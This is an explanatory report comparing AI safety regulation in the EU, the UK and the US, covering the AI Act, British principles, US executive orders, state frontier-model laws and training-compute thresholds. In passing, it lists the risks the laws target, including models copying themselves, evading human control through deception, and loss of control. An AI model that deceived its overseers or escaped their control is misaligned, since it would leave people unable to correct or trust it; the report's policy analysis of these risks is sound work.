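# AI safety regulation in the EU, the UK and the US, and how far it agrees

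## What AI safety regulation means and who makes it

AI safety regulation is the body of statutes and government orders meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In practice it also includes the codes and promises that companies accept under government pressure. The European Commission proposed the first broad AI statute in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the other rules date from 2023 or later. The European Union regulates by statute, and its AI Act covers systems ranging from software that sorts job applications to the largest language models. The United Kingdom relies mainly on testing and advice, and leaves enforcement to existing regulators. In the United States, Congress has passed no general AI law, so regulation consists mostly of presidential orders, state laws and company pledges.

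### Models, systems and platforms

Most of the rules apply to either an AI model or an AI system. A model is the trained program. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model, for present-day neural networks, as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus other parts, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT is a system that contains GPT models. The AI Act makes much the same distinction. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, have no category of their own. The European Commission treats an agent as typically a system with a general-purpose model inside it,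 so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

The EU gives different duties to the company that provides a model and the company that builds a product on it. Sun and colleagues describe two cases in which authorities acted on the product but not the underlying model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI got the ban lifted by adding disclosures to the product, but these could not remove the personal data, which may well have remained in the model. In a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and held them, not the model's maker, at fault.

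The same study found that most official definitions of AI derive from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. This shared source shows in the US and EU definitions, which are similar. US law has defined AI since 2020 as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The EU definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also begins with a "machine-based system", then adds that it works with some degree of autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs, and may pursue implicit objectives as well as explicit ones.

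The EU, the UK and the US differ more in how they single out powerful models. The EU's legal term is "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify. The EU puts extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if the law presumes it to be at least as capable as the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as such. American and British officials more often speak of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and US state laws define these by the computing power used to train them.

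Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but it appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training ends, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone tests it.

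An online platform is a service that carries content its users post, such as X, YouTube or Facebook. Platforms have their own statutes, mostly separate from AI law. Platforms matter to this report because AI-generated images and text spread through them, and because some of the companies that run them also build frontier models.

### Two senses of "AI safety"

People use "AI safety" in two senses, and a good deal of confusion about regulation comes from sliding between them.

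In the narrow sense, safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable models. The usual worries are that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, that it carries out or assists a large cyberattack, or that humans lose control of it. US state laws on frontier models use safety in this sense. A comparison of state bills and international frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that every US bill in its sample covers weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with minimal human control, and that most also cover loss of control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also separates safety, the management of risks from powerful models, from security, the protection of models against theft and malicious use, a distinction that official documents rarely make so carefully.

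The wide sense comes from European product law, where a toy or a lift is unsafe if it can injure the person using it. The AI Act extends that idea to rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk uses as those that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and its examples include exam scoring, software that sorts CVs, and credit scoring that denies people loans. None of these could kill thousands of people, but they can treat a person unfairly without anyone being able to find out why. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" also includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, alongside deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

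The UK's institute and the US state laws on frontier models keep mostly to the narrow sense of AI safety. The EU regulates in both senses, since its duties for systemic-risk models deal with much the same dangers as the US state laws. A biased hiring tool can therefore be a safety matter in the EU but fall outside the British institute's work. Whether the three agree depends heavily on which sense of safety is meant.

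### How the label changed

Since 2025 the word "safety" has been disappearing from official names. The UK government set up the first publicly backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which was nearly true. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The government also continued to recognise the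 possibility of loss of control. Ten days after the renaming, it told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

The American change was more openly political. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Yet the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the evaluation of models for dangerous capabilities among the center's tasks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention loss of control by name, and comes closest in a reference to covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries'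 AI systems. In both countries, the renamed institutes seem to have retreated much more from arguments over bias and speech than from testing for weapons and cyberattacks.

International summits also dropped "safety" from their names. CSIS notes that the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023 was followed by an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in India in 2026.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new term covers exactly what the old statutory definition of AI covered, and existing statutes, regulations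 and contracts keep their wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

The order's term is awkward because it covers even spam filters, while technology companies already use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Federal agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that houses CAISI, now titles its main AI topic page *Super intelligence*. But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial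 intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicts that Congress will do the same. So far the order has changed the terminology but not which technologies the law covers.

### Who can make binding rules

In the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The proposal becomes law when the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, adopt the same text. Both can make large changes first. For example, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models was not in the Commission's original proposal. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and people in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. An EU directive, by contrast, sets a goal that each country must write into its own law. The Act applies to foreign developers when they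 place a model or system on the EU market. The Commission and national authorities share enforcement, with the Commission's AI Office supervising general-purpose models.

In the United Kingdom, Parliament makes statutes, and ministers can fill in details where a statute allows it. Parliament has legislated on online platforms but has passed no counterpart to the AI Act. Existing regulators apply existing law to AI within their own sectors. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covers banks and insurers, and the medicines regulator covers medical devices. A 2023 government white paper set out this arrangement, whose weakness is that a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. AISI studies such models, but it is a research body inside a government department and cannot order companies to do anything.

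Power is more divided in the United States. Congress can pass a statute that binds the whole country if both houses agree and the President signs it, or if two thirds of each house override a veto. The President can also act alone by executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry describes as a directive to officials of the executive branch to take or stop some action. An order can affect a private company only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the President. The 50 states can also pass their own laws, and they have acted first on frontier models. California and New York both enacted laws in 2025, and CSIS counts Illinois among the states that have since approved one. A federal statute could displace these laws, which lawyers call preemption. Trump's order of December 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial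 Intelligence* (2025), began a campaign against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome.

### Statutes, orders, codes and pledges

A statute is the firmest and slowest instrument that governments use to regulate AI. It binds companies, usually with fines for violations, and only a legislature can change it. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance came late, so the EU had to pass a second statute, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. The EU uses that term for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring or in the safety parts of products. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will not be in full effect until August 2028.

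An executive order takes effect as soon as a president signs it, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Joe Biden signed a long order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025.

A code of practice sets out in detail how a company can meet duties that a statute states only in general terms. The EU's code for general-purpose models, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Developers must still meet their duties under the Act, but they may show that they comply in some other way. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. However, the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard gives a company the legal presumption that it complies. As of October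 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

A voluntary pledge is not backed by a statute. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to manage severe risks from their models. Technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House on the day of the renaming order in 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Companies can agree to a pledge within weeks. They face no fine for breaking it, but they risk embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later.

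The instruments also overlap. Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes a scheme for government access to unreleased models that is voluntary for companies. Voluntary practices can also become law, which may matter more. Several AI companies were already writing safety frameworks, their own plans for finding and reducing severe risks, before any law required them. California then made publishing such a framework a legal duty. According to CSIS, the state bills that passed resembled industry practice, while those that went well beyond it failed.

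### Chronology

| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | EU | The Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| 29 March 2023 | UK | A government white paper leaves AI to existing regulators. |
| 30 October 2023 | US | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. |
| November 2023 | UK | The government hosts the first AI Safety Summit and sets up its AI Safety Institute. |
| 12 July 2024 | EU | The AI Act appears in the Official Journal. |
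| 14 February 2025 | UK | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute. |
| 3 June 2025 | US | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI. |
| 10 July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. |
| September and December 2025 | US | The governors of California and then New York sign frontier-model laws. |
| 2 June 2026 | US | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary pre-release access to models. |
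| 2 August 2026 | EU | Most of the AI Act's rules begin to apply, but not those for high-risk systems. |
| 29 September 2026 | US | Trump signs Executive Order 14434, adopting "Super Intelligence". |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images takes effect. |

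## The first steps in Brussels, London and Washington, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission drafted its AI law when most commercial AI did one job, such as sorting applications or recognising faces. The EU therefore started with rules for products that have a known use and had to add rules for general-purpose models later. The British and American governments made most of their early choices in 2023, within a year or so of ChatGPT's release, so they considered general-purpose models almost from the start. They were much slower than the EU to impose legally binding rules.

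### The AI Act, from proposal to publication

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (21 April 2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission proposed to ban the unacceptable uses, a short list that included social scoring by governments.

High-risk uses would stay legal, but *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers, describes conditions they had to meet for access to the EU market. According to a summary by the European Parliament, providers would have to govern their data properly, keep documentation and records, inform users, provide for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* lists critical infrastructure, border control and the administration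 of justice among its examples of high-risk areas. The Commission also counted all remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, as high-risk.

Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carried only a transparency duty, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. The Commission left minimal-risk systems unregulated. It expected the vast majority of AI to fall into this group, and gave spam filters and video games as examples. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021) noted that providers of low-risk systems could still follow the high-risk rules voluntarily.

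The scheme came from product law. The European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) announced new rules for machinery on the same day as the AI rules. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks the safety of toys and electrical goods, were to enforce the AI rules, with a European board to help them cooperate.

Product law works best when a product has a single purpose, but a large language model has many. The same model can summarise a novel or advise a patient, so its maker could not easily tell which tier applied. According to Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, a spring 2024 comparison co-written by an official of the EU's AI Office, the Commission's draft concentrated on AI as a product with an intended use. The Council's position of 2022 and the Parliament's of 2023 then extended the law to general-purpose AI. The Council had taken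 up the subject before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 brought it to public attention, but the full chapter on models came afterwards.

Fear of powerful models was one motive for the chapter, and commercial concerns were another. Small European companies were building products on models they had not made and could not inspect, and they worried about depending on a handful of suppliers. Civil society groups argued that without duties on the original developers, these smaller firms would face obligations they were badly placed to meet.

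The Parliament and the Council reached a political deal in December 2023, after heavy lobbying over the chapter on general-purpose models. The deal requires providers of these models to write technical documentation, summarise their training content and explain how they respect copyright. It exempts most open-source models from much of this. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce those risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Representatives of all 27 member states endorsed the text in February 2024, the Parliament approved it in March, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

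The Act, the strictest AI law of the three, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it did not yet require developers to do anything at the end of that year. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025.

### Britain's five principles

The British government set out its plan on 29 March 2023, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It rested on five principles:

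- safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and withstand attack
- transparency and explainability, to an appropriate degree: people should be able to learn when a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions
- fairness: systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
- accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system
- contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision made with AI

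Ministers added, however, that the plan would create no new rights or routes to redress. Anyone treated unfairly by an AI system would have to rely on existing law, such as the Equality Act or data protection law.

Ministers chose not to give the principles statutory force, at least initially, because they feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation. Existing regulators would apply the principles within their own fields. The government rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the existing ones. It expected to legislate later for a modest duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, but only if monitoring showed a need. That duty would have affected companies only through their regulators.

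The government justified this arrangement by arguing that risk depends on use, so a chatbot that handles returns for a clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. It also thought it disproportionate to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, since some of it only detects scratches on machinery. Here it disagreed with the European Commission, which wanted the law itself to list the sensitive uses. The British government left regulators to judge which uses were sensitive, and admitted that many of them lacked the technical expertise to do so.

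The white paper acknowledged that sector regulators would find it hard to cover foundation models, then the British and American term for what EU law calls general-purpose models. But it called specific action on them "premature" and warned that putting too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation. It went further than the rest of the plan in suggesting that the government could monitor training compute, perhaps through a statutory duty to report models above a certain size. The US government adopted such a duty seven months later, but Britain never did.

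The white paper also mentioned a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Its stated job was to build British capability in these models and help the country benefit from them, which sounds more like industrial policy than safety. By November 2023, when the government hosted the Bletchley summit, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test advanced models. The King's Speech that month, which lists the government's planned legislation, contained no AI bill.

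### London's change of mind in February 2024

In its 2024 reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government kept the five principles but dropped the claim that existing regulators could cover everything. It accepted that the sector-by-sector approach might miss highly capable general-purpose systems and leave their developers unaccountable. It expected that all countries would eventually want some mandatory measures for such systems.

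British officials illustrated the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects a qualified candidate, Ms Smith. A British company built the tool on a foreign developer's foundation model, which had been trained on biased employment data. Ms Smith brings a discrimination claim. The accountancy firm would usually be liable, although it was least able to find or fix the fault. Small European firms had made much the same complaint in Brussels, and the problem led British officials towards a similar answer. They considered placing duties on the model's developer.

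The government suggested that such duties would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems, whom officials would identify by a combination of training compute and tests of dangerous capabilities. Possible requirements included transparency about training data, risk management and rules on corporate governance. Officials also asked when a developer might have to pause work on a model, but gave no answer.

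They then set demanding conditions for any legislation. Ministers would have to find that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also need to be confident that the new rules would reduce the risk without unduly limiting innovation or competition. A minister who did not want to legislate could probably always find one of these conditions unmet. Yet the same document warned that intense competition might make companies' incentives diverge from the public good, which is a good reason to doubt voluntary measures.

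In the meantime the UK government relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The technology secretary had asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and all seven did. Leading companies had also promised the new AI Safety Institute priority access to their models. The institute could raise a dangerous finding with the developer, but it would not certify any model as safe. Ministers promised an update on possible new duties by the end of 2024, but their party lost the general election in July.

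### Washington's framework and pledges

According to Brookings, the White House released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 to protect Americans' rights and safety. NIST followed in January 2023 with the AI Risk Management Framework, a manual that Congress had requested by statute. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary. It covers all kinds of AI and divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks in context), measure and manage. It sets no limit on acceptable risk and no penalty for ignoring its advice, but it gave companies and officials a common vocabulary. Both the White House pledges and Biden's executive order drew on the framework.

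On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to make promises about their models. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight promises:

1. The companies would subject their models to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, both inside the company and with outsiders.
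2. They would work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. They would invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft.
4. They would offer rewards to outsiders who found and reported flaws.
5. They would develop watermarks or other ways to show that audio or images came from AI.
6. They would publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and test results.
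7. They would prioritise research on social risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. They would build AI to help with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The testing promise was the most specific. It covered biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. Several of the other promises used verbs such as "invest" and "prioritise" and set no deadlines, so they committed companies to little more than effort.

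The scope was narrow too. Promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those existing models. The main promises therefore covered only models that the companies had not yet released. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

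### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Most of it gave federal agencies instructions on subjects from workers' rights to immigration, but one part required private developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

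Biden based this demand on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act helps the government ensure that American industry can supply the national defence, and it allows the President to demand information for studies of industry's capacity to do so. Earlier orders had passed this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau later explained in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which powerful models existed, how reliable they were, how well their owners protected them, and what an enemy might do with them.

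That reasoning was plausible but somewhat strained, because it treated the results of safety tests as part of a survey of defence suppliers. One use the bureau listed for the information was deciding whether the government should stimulate the development of more such models. The order's reporting section also gave officials no power to delay or forbid a release, whatever the reports contained.

The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that work across many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards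 to stop people from using the dangerous abilities.

The order also set numerical thresholds, for use until the Commerce Department wrote better ones:

| What a company had | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster for training AI | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

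The figure for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The cluster threshold is consistent with the general one, since a cluster of that capacity running at its theoretical maximum would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take longer. Officials would still learn of machines that could, within weeks or months, produce a reportable model.

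Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training work, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they guarded the weights, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the results they had to report were those of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large clusters had to report only their existence, location and total computing power.

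Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This provision relied on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act.

On 26 January 2024, within its 90-day deadline for imposing the main duty, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed regular reporting, under which a company would notify the department every quarter if it planned to cross a threshold within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions, and the department would keep the answers confidential. The department also proposed to count clusters spread across several data centres if their network links were faster than 300 gigabits per second.

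The burden would have been small. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It also acknowledged that few, if any, models in use exceeded the model threshold; the duty was meant mainly for the next generation.

The quarterly reporting system never started. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November, and Biden left office before the department completed it. Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, through an order against what he called harmful executive actions. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the Federal Register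 (2025). Some tasks in Trump's order of June 2026 nonetheless resembled those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### How close the three were by late 2024

By the end of 2024, all three governments had singled out the most capable models for special attention. They wanted developers to test these models and disclose more about them, but used different means to pursue this.

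| At the end of 2024 | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials identified the most capable models | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | No fixed line; compute and capability tests under discussion | 10^26 operations, as an interim threshold |
| Testing | Developers would have to test systemic-risk models from August 2025 | AISI tested models with developers' agreement | Developers had to report the results of their own tests |
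| Disclosure | To the AI Office and to companies building on the model, from August 2025 | Safety policies, published at the government's request | To the Commerce Department, in confidence |
| Legal force for developers | A statute, with no duties yet in effect | None specific to AI | Compulsory reporting under an executive order |

Lawyers at Covington & Burling, writing in PLC Magazine (2023), summed up the position that December as "same goal, different paths". They found common ground in a focus on high-risk systems, labels for AI-generated content and an interest in technical standards. The agreement on high-risk systems was partly a matter of wording. The EU's draft used "high-risk" for systems such as border-control software, while the American order was concerned with models that might help to build weapons, and the British summit with frontier models. The overlap became much more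 solid once the EU added its duties for systemic-risk models, because the EU, the UK and the US were then all concerned with the same few developers.

The American compute threshold was ten times the European one. In spring 2024 Brookings knew of no model above the American threshold, but estimated that models from a few providers, including OpenAI and Google, could already be above the European one. It also found that the EU considered a wider range of risks. The Act's systemic risks included discrimination at scale and damage to human rights, whereas the American reporting duty dealt with threats to security and public health.

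The US and Britain were also concerned with rights. Biden's order had a long passage on civil rights, and fairness was one of Britain's five principles. As the Covington lawyers pointed out, the American order was in some respects broader than the AI Act, judging by the number of subjects it covered. But it dealt with discrimination mostly by instructing agencies to enforce existing law, and the British government left the matter to its regulators. Only the EU wrote new duties for companies across the whole economy. For this reason, the *Comparative Table on Approaches to AI Regulation*, which the law firm Steptoe compiled the same spring, called the Act "horizontal", in contrast to the sector-based approaches of the US and Britain.

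Observers at the time had some grounds to expect the three jurisdictions to move closer together. The EU was about to adopt its law, Steptoe read the British response as suggesting that mandatory rules would probably be necessary, and Brookings thought Biden's order could serve as a roadmap for legislation. But Brookings also noted that a later president could revoke the order. When Trump revoked it, Congress had not written the reporting duty into law. The states had not supplied a substitute either, since California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in September 2024.

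## Which models and which harms the rules cover

When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that the bill identified dangerous models by the size and cost of their training, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the size of their training, as do the EU's AI Act and the laws that New York and Illinois have since adopted.

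### The thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a training-compute threshold. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute its training used, because it does a single job. Providers of qualifying models have the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright.

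In the EU, the heavier duties for systemic risk apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, so training with less compute does not guarantee that a developer will avoid these duties.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to train past that threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

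A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, so CSIS is not quite right to treat the revenue test as a condition for being covered at all. The test determines which companies have heavier duties, such as writing a safety framework. This leaves a gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but few sales could train a very powerful model and have only the lighter duties.

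New York's final RAISE Act sets the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The final text, which the New York State Senate publishes, repeals that version. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

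Illinois adopted the same thresholds in SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The UK has no statutory threshold because the government never acted on its 2024 idea of combining compute with capability tests.

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^23 FLOP (Commission guideline) | Basic duties for general-purpose models |
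| EU | 10^25 FLOP (presumption in the Act), or designation by the Commission | Extra duties for systemic risk |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations | Lighter duties for every frontier developer |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Full duties for large frontier developers |
| UK | None | No duties specific to AI models |

The laws also differ in which companies they cover. California and New York regulate only the developers of frontier models. Illinois also places duties on the outside auditors who check those developers. The EU regulates model providers and, more lightly, companies that substantially retrain someone else's model. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on the owners of computing clusters, which none of these laws does.

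### A worked example

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

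Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a little over a third of California's threshold for frontier models. The developer would have the EU's extra duties if it offered the model in Europe, but it would not be a frontier developer in California.

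| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | EU basic duties | EU extra duties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should be the number in use, which can be a small fraction of the total. The rule also covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, so any later training has to be added to the estimate.

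The newest count of models above each compute threshold comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS reports as of May 2026. Epoch listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, roughly 18 models exceeded the EU's threshold for systemic risk. CSIS concluded that California's full duties would in practice apply to only two companies.

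That was probably an undercount even then, because developers seldom publish their training compute and outsiders can estimate it only for some models. The count also excludes models released in the second half of 2026. A company's legal duties depend on the actual training compute, which the company knows but Epoch may not.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Critics of the thresholds argue, for several reasons, that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

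Legislators became aware of this problem through the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a reported training cost of about $6 million. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the rule above, we can estimate its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold.

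An earlier version of New York's bill tried to close the gap with a category for distilled models that had cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS points out that another technique might produce small, powerful models without distillation, and the bill would not have covered them. New York dropped the category. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, aims to cover cheap models by counting what a developer has spent on all its models over the previous year, including the experiments that led to the final one.

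Developers also now do a great deal of computation after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the methods that succeed. SB 53 counts computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the model over the threshold. Illinois also counts later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's count is broader still, because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. That should cover at least some of the computation a larger model does when a smaller one is distilled from it.

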